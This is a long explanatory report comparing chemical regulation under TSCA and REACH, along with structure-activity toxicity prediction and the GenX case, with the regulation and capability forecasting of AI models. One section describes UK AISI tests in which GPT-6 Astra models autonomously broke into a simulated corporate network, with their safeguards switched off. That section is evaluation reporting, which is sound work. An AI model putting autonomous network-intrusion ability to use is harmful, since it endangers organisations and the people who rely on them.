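- The chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, in which case manufacture may begin.

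Any of the middle three requires EPA to issue an order that limits the chemical as far as necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk. The company may start production while it runs the required tests, but only as the order allows. If EPA misses the deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait.

The 1976 law let the agency restrict a new chemical for insufficient information only if another ground also applied. The amended law replaced that "and" with "or", so missing data alone can now justify a restriction. Congress still did not require a minimum set of tests, and the agency continues to receive notices with large gaps, but those gaps now count against the company.

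The results are very different from those of the old system, when EPA took action on fewer than 10 percent of notices, according to Denison. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's summary published in June, reports only 13 "not likely" findings so far that year. Every other completed review found that the chemical or its new use may present an unreasonable risk, which triggers an order. The difference arises because EPA is resolving doubts that it used to leave alone, not because companies began inventing far more dangerous chemicals in 2016. These figures do not show how many of the orders prevent harm.

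### "No data, no market" in the European Union

European law requires the data at the start. By the early 1980s the European Economic Community required a fixed set of tests on each new chemical, including any the company would not otherwise have run, and more tests as production grew. The EU's current chemicals regulation, REACH, took effect in 2007 and applies the rule "no data, no market" to old chemicals as well as new ones. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it and submit specified information, with more required for larger quantities.

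According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a list of required tests protects the public when neither the company nor the regulator realises that a particular result is essential, but it also makes companies pay for some tests that provide no useful information.

REACH is less strict than US law in some respects. Companies must submit data when they register a chemical, but they don't need approval to start production. They can generally start three weeks after filing unless the European Chemicals Agency objects, and they may use predictions from similar chemicals in place of some tests if they can justify them. US law has required a decision on each new chemical since 2016, but it doesn't require a fixed set of data.

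### Delay and the advantage of old chemicals

EPA now usually misses its 90-day deadline. Beveridge & Diamond put the backlog at 571 submissions on June 1, 2026, down only 13 since January. *House Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Legislation to Modernize TSCA* (2026), by another law firm, Bergeson & Campbell, reports January testimony from Kimberly Wise White of the American Chemistry Council, a trade association. She said that more than 80 percent of active reviews had passed the deadline and 60 percent had been pending for over a year. She also said the delays had led 70 percent of the association's members to introduce new chemicals outside the United States.

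Another witness, Carey, whose company had nine notices pending from 2020 and 2021, said that EPA received 593 notices in 2015 and only 154 in 2025, a fall of 74 percent that he attributed to innovation moving abroad. The 2016 amendments probably explain part of the fall, since companies have less reason to file in a country where they may wait for years. But the decline began long before the amendments. In early 1982 EPA was receiving more than 70 notices a month, a rate of over 840 a year. Exemptions that the agency adopted later in the 1980s removed some polymers and low-volume chemicals from the count. Since 2018 EPA has also raised the standard filing fee from $2,500 to $37,000, which may deter companies that expect a small market. Carey added that American spending on research and development had fallen 77 percent over the same decade. This cannot be true of the country as a whole, where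 such spending rose, so his figures may be unreliable.

Delay can also harm health. When Congress passed TSCA, about 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce, and Denison notes that none of them needed a review to stay there. A safer new chemical has to wait for review while the older one it would compete with stays on sale. Carey testified that one of his company's delayed substances was biodegradable. If it would have replaced a more harmful chemical, the delay has so far prolonged exposure to that chemical.

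The 2016 amendments also require EPA to evaluate older chemicals, but it does so slowly. Under a court-approved agreement, the agency has to complete eleven of these evaluations in 2026, and Beveridge & Diamond reported that it had finished one by late June. Reviewing new products strictly and old ones slowly favours the products already on the market.

### The 2026 House and Senate drafts

Both chambers of Congress have drafted changes to the law. The House draft of January 15 would revise many parts of it, while the Senate draft of February 26 focuses on new chemicals (Marrapese, 2026, *Proposed TSCA Amendments*). EPA's power to charge fees for its reviews was due to expire on September 30, and both drafts would renew it.

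The House draft would require EPA to assign a health assessor to each notice within ten days, meet the company within 30 days and explain any missed deadline. Those steps would have little effect on safety. The dispute is over what EPA may consider. EPA now reviews every use it can reasonably foresee, and the draft would limit it to the uses the company names. The draft would also require EPA to give the company's data priority over the agency's own models and over data on similar chemicals.

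Wise White argued that EPA studies irrelevant uses and so finds an unreasonable risk in every new chemical. That overstates the problem, because EPA made 13 "not likely" findings in the first half of 2026, and in most of the others it found only that a chemical *may* present such a risk. Tracey Woodruff, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, replied that companies would be able to choose which evidence the agency saw. Her objection is strong because the system requires no tests. If a company can decide both which studies to run and which uses EPA may examine, it controls most of the review.

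Other critics think the reviews are already too lenient. Bloomberg Law's *Critics Say EPA Chemicals Rule Fails to Protect Workers, Public* (2025) reports that the United Auto Workers and two environmental groups have asked a federal court to make EPA protect workers better and bar certain hazardous chemicals from quick approval. EPA had said its revised procedures would be protective, clearer and more efficient.

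Neither draft had become a bill by the end of June. In mid-November, Bergeson & Campbell's *Recent Federal Developments for November 2026* (2026) still listed "prospects for legislative activity" as a topic for a December industry meeting.

### The lawsuit over two semiconductor chemicals

On August 14, 2026, CHIPS Communities United and the Sierra Club asked a federal appeals court to review EPA's approval of two chemicals for making semiconductors. Both are photoacid generators, which release acid when light strikes them and help manufacturers etch patterns onto chips. They appear to be PFAS, a large family of fluorinated chemicals, many of which break down very slowly. Perkins (2026), reporting for the Guardian, could not be sure they were PFAS because EPA had redacted much of the record. According to Common Dreams, the agency treats even the chemicals' names as confidential business information.

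Earthjustice, the legal organisation representing the plaintiffs, sets out their case in its statement *Groups Sue EPA Over Approval of Toxic Semiconductor Chemicals*. EPA identified possible effects that include cancer, neurological damage and sudden death, and acknowledged that it lacked the information to calculate the full risk. It still allowed immediate use of the chemicals, which the plaintiffs say violates TSCA. Their lawyer told Perkins that the agency does not know what dose would be lethal.

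The best defence of the approvals is that the companies agreed, in consent orders, to stop manufacture at set time limits unless EPA receives the results of specified tests (Bergeson, 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*). EPA has also argued more generally that semiconductor plants use PFAS in a "closed-loop" system that limits exposure. Critics reply that the plants discharge PFAS waste into air and water (Environmental Health News, *EPA accelerates semiconductor PFAS approvals amid pollution concerns*).

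The suit also reflects distrust of EPA's policy of giving priority to chemicals for data centres. An agency spokesperson quoted in Inside Climate News' *EPA Moves to Prioritize Review of New Chemicals for Data Centers* called it "ridiculous" to claim the policy was a way around the law. Tom's Hardware's *EPA faces lawsuit over claims it fast-tracked approval* notes that it is unclear whether these two approvals were connected to the policy. Both were quick, since their notice numbers date from the fiscal year that began in October 2025, while Carey's company has been waiting since 2020.

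In nearly every order, EPA finds that the chemical may present an unreasonable risk, so the same finding for these chemicals does not show that the agency broke the law. An order can protect workers even when nobody has measured the harmful dose, as long as almost none of the chemical reaches them. The evidence on leaks and discharges therefore matters more than the list of possible effects.

### What the same process would do with an AI model

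An AI law copied from the 1976 version of TSCA would require a developer to notify an agency 90 days before releasing a model, describe its intended uses and hand over the results of any tests already run. If the submission included nothing on whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, officials would have to guess from earlier models. Unless they found grounds for concern, the developer could release the model after the 90 days, so developers that avoided tests that might reveal hazards would get through review most easily.

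If an AI law copied the 2016 version of TSCA, the missing test would itself be grounds for an order. The agency could let the developer serve a limited number of customers from its own computers, but forbid it to publish the weights and set a deadline for the test results. This is the part of TSCA most worth copying, because it lets people use a model before testing is finished without assuming that an untested model is safe. It wouldn't work if the developer intended to publish the weights at once, because no later order could recall the copies. In that case the agency would have to require the results first, as the EU does for chemicals.

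Legislators would also have to decide what counts as new. EPA can check its Inventory to see whether a chemical is new, but AI models keep changing after release. If any update made a model new, the agency would soon have a backlog like EPA's, even with only a handful of leading developers to review. If no update did, developers could avoid review by continually extending an existing model. TSCA's exemption for mixtures would be especially risky to copy, because it would let a company combine several reviewed models with search tools and other software and release the result without notifying the agency, even though the combination might be able to do things that none of its parts can do alone.

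## Predicting toxicity from similar chemicals and capabilities from earlier models

EPA often has to review a chemical that nobody has tested. According to EPA's *About Using Predictive Models and Tools To Assess Chemicals under TSCA*, the agency's scientists may need to predict more than 150 attributes of a single chemical, from its physical properties to its effects on wildlife. They rely heavily on structure-activity reasoning, inferring these attributes from tested chemicals with similar structures. AI developers and evaluators similarly use earlier models to forecast the next model's capabilities.

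### Analogs, categories and regressions

The simplest method, which toxicologists call read-across, uses a single analog. An assessor looks for a tested chemical with the same reactive parts and a similar size and solubility, then assumes that the new chemical will have roughly the same effect. EPA has software that searches for possible analogs and sorts long lists of chemicals by structure, but the assessor still has to judge whether a resemblance matters. EPA reviewed GenX, a PFAS, partly by analogy with the chemical it replaced.

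Small differences in structure can greatly change a chemical's toxicity. The body turns the solvent hexane into 2,5-hexanedione, which damages nerves. Moving one of its two oxygen atoms to the neighbouring carbon gives 2,4-hexanedione, which has the same chemical formula but does not cause this damage in rats. The spacing of the oxygen atoms matters because only 2,5-hexanedione can form a certain ring structure with proteins in nerve fibres.

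The order may be reversed for aquatic life. *Methodology Document for the ECOlogical Structure-Activity Relationship Model (ECOSAR) Class Program* (Wright, Fay and colleagues, 2022) lists the linear beta-diketones, the family that includes 2,4-hexanedione, among the chemicals that can be more toxic than their solubility suggests. A chemical can therefore be a good analog for only some of another chemical's effects.

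If several tested chemicals share a structure and their effects follow a pattern, EPA can treat them as a category and use the group's known hazards to predict those of any new member. In the early 1980s, new benzidine dyes were suspected of being hazardous on this basis before anyone had tested them. For cancer, EPA also uses OncoLogic, a program whose decision rules are based on what scientists know about how particular structures cause tumours.

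When a category has enough tested members, chemists can fit an equation, called a quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR), that relates toxicity to a measurable property. Some of the data come from earlier reviews. *History of EPI Suite™ and future perspectives on chemical property estimation* explains that companies have occasionally submitted test results with their notices over the past 40 years, and that EPA has used these to improve its models.

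### Predicting toxicity to fish with ECOSAR

ECOSAR is EPA's program for predicting toxicity to fish, water fleas and algae. Its main input is the octanol-water partition coefficient, or Kow, which measures how readily a chemical dissolves in fat rather than water. Octanol is an oily alcohol that stands in for the fat in cell membranes. A chemical that settles at a concentration 1,000 times higher in octanol than in water has a Kow of 1,000 and a log Kow of 3. The program's main output for fish is the LC50, the concentration that kills half of them within 96 hours, so a lower LC50 means a more toxic chemical.

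The program assigns the chemical to a class, puts the chemical's log Kow into the equation for that class, and then uses its molecular weight to convert the answer into milligrams per litre.

Take phenyl glycidyl ether, which manufacturers use in epoxy resins. It belongs to the mono epoxides, molecules with one small, strained ring that reacts easily with other substances, including those in living cells. ECOSAR's equation for this class, with the LC50 in millimoles per litre, is:

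log LC50 = 0.0922 − 0.5459 × log Kow

Phenyl glycidyl ether has an estimated log Kow of 1.6, so the equation predicts a log LC50 of −0.78, or an LC50 of about 0.17 millimoles per litre. Multiplying by the molecular weight of 150 gives 25 milligrams per litre. The measured value is 43 milligrams per litre, so the prediction is too low by a factor of about 1.7. This example illustrates the method but doesn't test it, because phenyl glycidyl ether is one of the seven chemicals to which EPA fitted the equation.

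The choice of class can affect a prediction more than the calculation does. Chemicals that do not react in the body, such as simple alcohols and ethers, are classed as neutral organics. Unilever's *Exploring an underlying assumption of baseline toxicity QSARs for fish* gives the equation for that class. If an assessor applied this equation to phenyl glycidyl ether by mistake, the predicted LC50 would be about 280 milligrams per litre, which would make the chemical look more than six times safer than it is.

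The gap is far larger for methyl isothiocyanate, a pesticide breakdown product. EPA ran it through an earlier version of ECOSAR, which assigned it to the thiocyanates and predicted an LC50 of 0.079 milligrams per litre. With the same log Kow, the neutral organics equation gives about 255 milligrams per litre, more than 3,000 times higher.

EPA has much better evidence for some classes than for others. The fish equation for neutral organics is based on tests of 296 chemicals, while the equation for one group of haloketones is based on five. Two of the seven epoxides are trade secrets, so outside scientists can't check them. The published table lists two others as 1,2-epoxyhexane and 1,2-epoxyoctane, each with a molecular weight of 330. Molecules with those names weigh about 100 and 128, so either the names or the weights are wrong. With only seven chemicals in the set, such a mistake could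 noticeably shift the fitted line.

ECOSAR contains about 700 equations for 111 classes, and 161 of them rely on shortcuts to fill gaps in the data. Reactive chemicals tend to behave more like neutral organics as their log Kow rises, so when EPA has only one measurement for a class, it draws a line from that measurement to the point where the two groups should meet. The equation for phenol amines' effect on algae comes from a test of a single chemical. Another shortcut assumes that the concentration that harms fish over a long period is a tenth of the one that kills them quickly, although measured ratios between the two range from 1 to 26 across species and classes.

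### The range within which a prediction can be trusted

A QSAR's applicability domain is the set of chemicals for which its predictions are reliable enough to use. ECOSAR's equations for short-term toxicity to fish generally apply up to a log Kow of 5. Above that, so little of the chemical dissolves in water that EPA expects no effect within four days. The limit for long-term effects is 8. EPA also advises against using ECOSAR for chemicals with a molecular weight above 1,000, because their molecules are generally too large to pass through a fish's gills.

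Endrin, an old insecticide, shows how badly a prediction can fail outside the domain. It appears in the same table as phenyl glycidyl ether because it contains an epoxide ring, but EPA left endrin out when fitting the equation. With endrin's estimated log Kow of 5.5, the equation gives an LC50 of about 0.47 milligrams per litre. The measured value is 0.00041, so endrin is more than 1,000 times as toxic as predicted. Applying the log Kow limit would have given an even less accurate prediction, that endrin has no short-term effect at all.

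The weight limit has exceptions too. Some positively charged polymers with molecular weights above a million are highly toxic to fish because they act on the surface of the gills and don't need to enter the body. An assessor has to know how a chemical causes harm to tell whether a limit applies to it.

ECOSAR does not enforce these limits. It accepts molecules of any weight and leaves users to check the results against the limits. Wright and colleagues explain that EPA has to decide on every chemical submitted, including those outside the domain, and that its staff judge the extra uncertainty case by case. This approach is reasonable if doubt leads EPA to request tests, but the 1976 law made such requests difficult.

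### The 1993 comparison with European test results

European law required tests on each new chemical, so EPA could check its methods by making predictions from a chemical's structure and comparing them with the test results. EPA and its European counterparts published the final report of this joint project in July 1993. According to Wright and colleagues, the predictions were accurate 60 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the effect or property.

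An accuracy of 60 percent is poor for a decision that nobody will revisit, but it may be good enough to choose which chemicals to test first. Wright and colleagues argue that regulators should judge accuracy by whether a prediction puts a chemical in the right hazard band, because the band often determines the decision. International labelling rules separate these bands at 1, 10 and 100 milligrams per litre for short-term toxicity to aquatic life. The prediction for phenyl glycidyl ether is correct by that standard, since 25 and 43 fall in the same band. The prediction of 280 from the wrong class would have put it among the chemicals that need no warning.

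A single accuracy figure can mislead. If 90 percent of new chemicals were harmless to fish, a method that called every chemical harmless would be right 90 percent of the time but would find none of the hazardous ones. The most important figure for a regulator is the share of hazardous chemicals that the method misses, because the regulator may never request tests for those chemicals.

A more recent check by Unilever compares the neutral organics equation with theory. Neutral organics dissolve in cell membranes and cause narcosis, a loss of consciousness similar to general anaesthesia. The theory assumes that fish die when the concentration in their membranes reaches 100 millimoles per kilogram, whatever the chemical. The lethal concentration in water is then 100 divided by the ratio of the chemical's concentration in the membrane to its concentration in water. If membranes absorb chemicals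 about as readily as octanol does, the theory gives nearly the same line as ECOSAR's equation and two others that scientists fitted to test data. At a log Kow of 3, all four predict lethal concentrations within a factor of two of one another.

This agreement is good evidence that the equation describes a real mechanism, at least for chemicals that act by narcosis. However, these equations do not explicitly account for how fish break chemicals down, which can make a chemical more or less harmful.

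### Scaling laws and forecasts of AI capabilities

The most reliable forecasts in AI concern training loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next fragment of text. Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained more than 400 models in 2022 and fitted this equation:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of text fragments in its training data. The first term is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion fragments, the equation gives a loss of 1.94. Doubling both numbers takes about four times as much computation and lowers the loss to 1.89. Researchers at Epoch AI later found errors in the fit and obtained different constants, but the general form has held up well.

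A developer can use such an equation to decide how large a model to train, but a regulator learns little from it. Nobody can tell from a fall of 0.05 in the loss whether the larger model will be able to break into a company's network. Predicting that requires a second, much less reliable equation that relates loss or computation to performance on particular tasks.

One way to find the second equation is to extrapolate from smaller versions of the same model. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 describes predicting how often the model would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. OpenAI assumed that the average of −log(pass rate) would fall as a power of the computation, α × C^(−k), where C is the amount of computation and α and k are fitted to the small models' results. The forecast was quite accurate. But OpenAI also reported a task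 on which larger models had done worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

Outsiders who cannot train a series of small models can compare published ones. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto did this in 2024 with about 100 models from different developers. They combined each model's scores on standard benchmarks into a few measures of general ability, S, and fitted an S-shaped curve for each harder task:

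log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × S

In this equation, p is the share of the task's problems that the model solves. Within a family of models, S rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training computation. The method works best when some earlier models have partly succeeded. If every earlier model scored zero, the data cannot show where the curve begins to rise.

Forecasters can also extend a trend over time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI systems can complete on their own, measured by the time human experts need for them. If that length doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, which would make the tasks 2.8 times longer after a year. By February 2026 its estimate for tasks completed with 80 percent reliability was 4.7 months, according to Help Net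 Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, which would make them 5.9 times longer after a year. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded that trend.

AISI was right that the tasks would get longer, but it underestimated the pace twice within about six months. Underestimating the pace is more dangerous for a regulator than overestimating it, because it leaves less time to prepare than expected. The estimates also depend on the test conditions. AISI found that giving models more computing power during a test changes how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving.

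Researchers disagree about whether models gain abilities suddenly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps come from scoring a task as all or nothing. For example, a model might have to complete 32 steps in a row, with the same chance of success at each. If that chance rises from 90 to 98 percent, its chance of finishing rises from 3 to 52 percent, so a modest improvement looks like a sudden jump. This explains some of the jumps, and it suggests that evaluators should score the steps as well as the outcome. But an attacker who completes most of the steps needed to break into a network may still fail, so a regulator has to care about the outcome even if the skill behind it improved gradually.

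### The Zero Energy test

In December 2026, AISI reported a result that most of these methods would have failed to predict. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests of whether three OpenAI models could break into AISI's hardest simulated company network without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but its successors, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run.

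*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the network, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier AISI networks contained a weakness for models to find, but nobody deliberately put one into Zero Energy.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
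|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI switched off the safeguards meant to stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the simulation had no security team watching for intruders and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a member of the public could do with the released model against a company that defends itself.

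It is much stronger evidence of a difference between the models. Eleven successes in eleven runs would be unlikely if GPT-6 Astra's true success rate were below about 76 percent, although leaving out unfinished runs may have inflated its results. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, behavior it had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) also reports that the pace of progress surprised the institute. A regulator who treated GPT-5.6 Sol as the closest analog for GPT-6 Astra would have predicted that Astra would fail.

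The change looked less abrupt in other tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real systems. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the highest category, "Elite". On another set, which required complete attacks, the average success rate rose from 27 to 59 percent.

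These results suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol already had part of the skill, though this wasn't apparent from its record of failure on Zero Energy. They also show that tasks are hard to rank by difficulty, since the older model did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

AISI had scored models on an earlier simulated network by how many of an attack's 32 steps they completed. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, in three of ten attempts. According to AISI, it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. Anyone following the average would have seen that models were getting close before the first one succeeded. Step-by-step scores are more useful for forecasting than a list of passes and failures, though even they would not have shown how soon a model would defeat a network as well defended as Zero Energy.

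Testing the new model directly did give a warning. While Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI said that the model's preliminary evaluation results were so strong that the company could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's definition of that level includes the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. AISI said its own results supported that rating for both Astra models.

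### Why predictions work better for chemicals

Chemists have more cases to learn from than AI evaluators do, at least for common types of chemical. EPA scientists measured the toxicity of over 800 chemicals to one species, the fathead minnow. In its first two years, AISI tested just over 30 advanced AI systems, across several kinds of ability. Those systems came from a small number of developers, who often build each model on the methods of the last, so they provide less independent evidence than 30 unrelated systems would. Chemists lose this advantage for rare classes of chemical, and an equation based on one phenol amine is weaker than most AI forecasts.

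Chemists also understand the mechanism behind their best predictions. They know why neutral organics harm fish, and before anyone runs a test they can see whether a molecule has an epoxide ring, a reactive group that makes neutral organics a poor guide to its toxicity. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a model becomes good at hacking, and they cannot tell from its design that it belongs to a different class from its predecessors. AISI measures its trend from late 2024, when developers introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. That change likewise made older models a poor guide to newer ones, but forecasters could measure its effect only afterwards.

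Chemists also measure something more stable. EPA prefers fish tests run under standard conditions, such as neutral water of a certain hardness, and a sound test from the 1980s is still useful. An AI model's score depends on the tools and computing time that testers give it, and AI tests become less informative as models improve. Two models have now solved Zero Energy in every completed run, so AISI will need a harder test to tell whether the next model is better.

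However, checking a prediction can take much less time for an AI model than for a chemical. A short-term fish test takes four days, but a standard cancer study in rodents takes about two years. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, then tested GPT-6.2 Astra on it between November 10 and 13. It can reuse the network for other developers' models and expects to test some. A regulator with a suitable test therefore has little reason to rely on a forecast when deciding whether to allow a release.

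Developers and evaluators still need forecasts for decisions they make before there is a model to test. A developer has to protect the weights against theft from the moment they exist, and evaluators need months to build a difficult test. AISI's experience suggests that both should prepare for faster progress than the latest trend implies.

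## GenX: a replacement chemical that passed review

GenX is the common name for two fluorinated chemicals that DuPont introduced to replace PFOA, an older PFAS, in making non-stick plastics such as Teflon. EPA allowed DuPont to make the two chemicals under a consent order in January 2009. In June 2017, residents of Wilmington, North Carolina, learned from their local newspaper that GenX was in their drinking water. EPA had judged the new chemicals partly by their resemblance to PFOA. Its scientists foresaw much of the danger, and the main failures were not in predicting it.

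### Why DuPont gave up PFOA

PFOA helps fluorinated plastics form in water during manufacture. Its carbon-fluorine bonds make it useful but also extremely hard to break down. By the 2000s scientists had found it in human blood and in wildlife, including marine mammals, and animal studies had linked it to developmental and reproductive harm.

PFOA had also polluted drinking water around DuPont's Washington Works plant in West Virginia. In 2006 DuPont agreed to treat or replace any nearby supply that contained at least 0.50 parts per billion. According to a later EPA order, the plant cut its annual releases to air and water by more than 99 percent between 2000 and the end of 2006. DuPont and seven other companies also agreed that year to work towards eliminating PFOA by 2015.

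DuPont therefore needed a chemical that would do the same job without staying in the body for years. GenX has the same kind of carbon-fluorine bonds as PFOA, but its molecule is shorter, with six carbon atoms instead of eight, and an oxygen atom interrupts the chain. According to *GenX uptake by wheat and rice in flooded and non-flooded soils*, manufacturers chose it because it seemed less likely to accumulate in living things, although they had little data on how the body handles it.

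### What EPA knew and required in 2009

DuPont filed two premanufacture notices in 2008, one for an acid and one for its ammonium salt, the replacement for PFOA. The notices contained far more data than most. DuPont supplied 28-day studies in rats and mice, tests for genetic damage, short-term tests on aquatic life and measurements of how fast rats cleared the chemicals. It had no long-term study and no data on cancer.

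EPA's *Consent Order and Determinations Supporting Consent Order* records that the agency's scientists expected both chemicals to be highly persistent in the environment. They also feared that the chemicals could accumulate in living things and be toxic to people, wild mammals and birds. They based these concerns partly on DuPont's tests and partly on analogy with PFOA and PFOS, another older PFAS. The scientists thought the data indicated "a different and less toxic profile" for GenX, but they wanted more evidence because GenX would persist and might replace PFOA on a large scale.

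EPA's reviewers also read DuPont's animal studies more cautiously than DuPont did. The company's investigators put the highest harmless dose for male rats at 30 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, and treated the changes they saw as normal variation or adaptation. EPA's reviewer saw signs of harm to the blood and liver at lower doses and set the figure at 0.3, a hundred times lower. In mice, the reviewer found signs of anaemia and liver effects at doses above 0.1.

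EPA concluded that it had too little information for a reasoned evaluation, that the chemicals might present an unreasonable risk, and that DuPont would make and release substantial quantities. The resulting order had four main requirements:

- DuPont had to capture and destroy, or recycle, 99 percent of the GenX in its wastewater and air emissions.
- Workers had to wear protective equipment. DuPont could avoid the respirator rule by keeping GenX in workplace air below 0.01 milligrams per cubic metre, a limit that EPA copied from the one for PFOA's ammonium salt.
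- Before production passed a certain volume, DuPont had to study how rats and mice absorb and excrete GenX, and how it affects reproduction in mammals and birds and the long-term health of fish and water fleas. For the two mammal studies, the deadline could be two years after production began, if that came later.
- Before production passed a higher volume, DuPont had to complete a 90-day toxicity study and a long-term study of chronic effects and cancer.

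The public version of the order omits both production volumes. DuPont had to deliver its test results 14 weeks before passing each one. If the results showed that the order was not protective enough, EPA could demand new restrictions, and DuPont would have to comply, contest the finding or stop production.

The order set no deadline for other tests, which covered how GenX breaks down in soil, sediment and sewage, and whether it accumulates in fish. The order's restrictions would stay in force until EPA was satisfied, but DuPont could put these tests off indefinitely, even though persistence and accumulation were among EPA's main concerns.

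### GenX in the Cape Fear River

DuPont made GenX at Fayetteville Works, a plant beside the Cape Fear River upstream of Wilmington. North Carolina DEQ's *60-Day Notice of Intent to Suspend NPDES Permit NC0003573* (2017), a letter from the state's environmental regulator, recounts an August 2010 meeting at which DuPont said it would make GenX in a closed loop and release none into the river. The company never mentioned the chemical in its applications to renew its water permit.

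By 2016 researchers had reported GenX at a drinking-water intake 90 miles downstream, at concentrations of up to 4,500 nanograms per litre (about 4,500 parts per trillion), according to the review article *Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS)*. The contamination affected more than 200,000 residents.

By then Chemours, which DuPont spun off in 2015, had taken over the plant. On June 12, 2017, after the newspaper reports, Chemours told state officials that Fayetteville Works had for decades produced GenX as an unwanted byproduct and routinely discharged it into the river. According to a timeline from the North Carolina General Assembly, these discharges began in 1980 and came from the plant's "Vinyl Ether Process", which makes other chemicals. GenX had therefore been entering the river for 29 years before EPA signed the consent order.

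On June 21 Chemours began sending the wastewater away by tanker for incineration. It soon measured more GenX at the discharge point than it expected, and in July North Carolina DEQ confirmed that additional sources at the plant had been stopped. GenX had also reached private wells, some of which contained about 4,000 nanograms per litre. The state later required Chemours to stop discharging process wastewater, drastically reduce emissions and supply water to thousands of households with contaminated wells, according to North Carolina DEQ's *GenX Investigation*.

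State officials had no federal limit to apply, so in June 2017 they set their own safe level at 70,909 nanograms per litre. Chemours pointed out that the river contained far less than that, and said it believed its emissions had not affected the safety of drinking water. The state then lowered its health goal to 140 nanograms per litre, about a five-hundredth of the original level.

### The 2021 toxicity assessment and the 2024 limit

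In 2018 EPA proposed a reference dose for lifetime exposure of 80 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day. The final figure, published in October 2021, was 3 nanograms, as the Food Packaging Forum's *US EPA publishes final toxicity assessment for GenX chemicals* reports. Applying both figures to the 70-kilogram adult from the earlier example, who drinks two litres of water a day, gives the following hazard quotients:

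| GenX in water (nanograms per litre) | Where the figure comes from | Quotient with the 2018 draft | Quotient with the 2021 dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,909 | North Carolina's first safe level | 25 | 675 |
| 4,500 | Highest level reported at the intake | 1.6 | 43 |
| 140 | North Carolina's revised health goal | 0.05 | 1.3 |
| 10 | Federal limit of 2024 | 0.004 | 0.1 |

The first state level was therefore unsafe by either federal standard. The 4,500 figure is a peak, so the average level of GenX in the water people drank over a lifetime was probably lower.

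EPA attributed the lower dose to new research, according to E&E News' *EPA deems ‘forever chemical’ haunting N.C. toxic to humans*. But some of the evidence was more than a decade old. EPA's *Human Health Toxicity Values for Hexafluoropropylene Oxide (HFPO) Dimer Acid* (2021) also re-examines two mouse studies that DuPont completed in 2010, using government pathologists' second review of the animals' livers.

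A reference dose can also be low because of scientific uncertainty. EPA starts with a dose from an animal study and divides it by factors that allow for uncertainties such as gaps in the data and differences between animals and people. One factor allows for the difference between a short study and a lifetime of exposure. The reference dose for shorter exposure to GenX is 30 nanograms, ten times the lifetime figure. In March 2022, a law firm acting for Chemours asked EPA to withdraw the assessment, arguing that it ignored relevant research and significantly overstated the risk to people (Arnold & Porter, 2022). EPA replied that June and kept its figures.

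In April 2024 EPA set a national drinking-water limit of 10 nanograms per litre for GenX, but the limit may be struck down or rescinded. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water* reports that EPA, under a new administration, asked a federal appeals court in September 2025 to strike down the limit because the agency had not followed the required public-comment procedure. The court refused in January 2026, finding the merits "not so clear as to warrant summary action". In May EPA proposed to rescind the limit, and in September the court heard the water utilities' and industry's challenge to the wider rule. Jones (2026), in *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*, reports that EPA had not finalized the proposal by November 21. The limit therefore remained law, though water systems have until 2029 to meet it.

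### The argument that GenX leaves the body faster

The best argument for GenX is that the body gets rid of it much faster than PFOA. In the data DuPont gave EPA, the clearance time was 12 to 28 hours in male rats and 4 to 8 hours in females. People take two to four years to eliminate half the PFOA in their bodies. With a constant daily intake, the amount in the body levels off at:

amount in the body = daily intake × half-life / 0.693

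A chemical with a half-life of one day builds up in the body to about 1.4 days' intake, compared with almost 1,600 days' intake for one with a half-life of three years. GenX would therefore build up little in people if they clear it nearly as fast as rats do, but rats are an uncertain guide because they also clear PFOA much faster than people do.

Evidence from Wilmington supports the company on this point. *Changing the structure of PFOA and PFOS* reports that researchers took blood from 289 adults and 55 children in 2017 and 2018 and could not detect GenX in any of them. The plant had largely stopped its discharges by then, but PFOA from years of drinking contaminated water would still have been in their blood. The study cannot show how much GenX people carried while the discharges continued.

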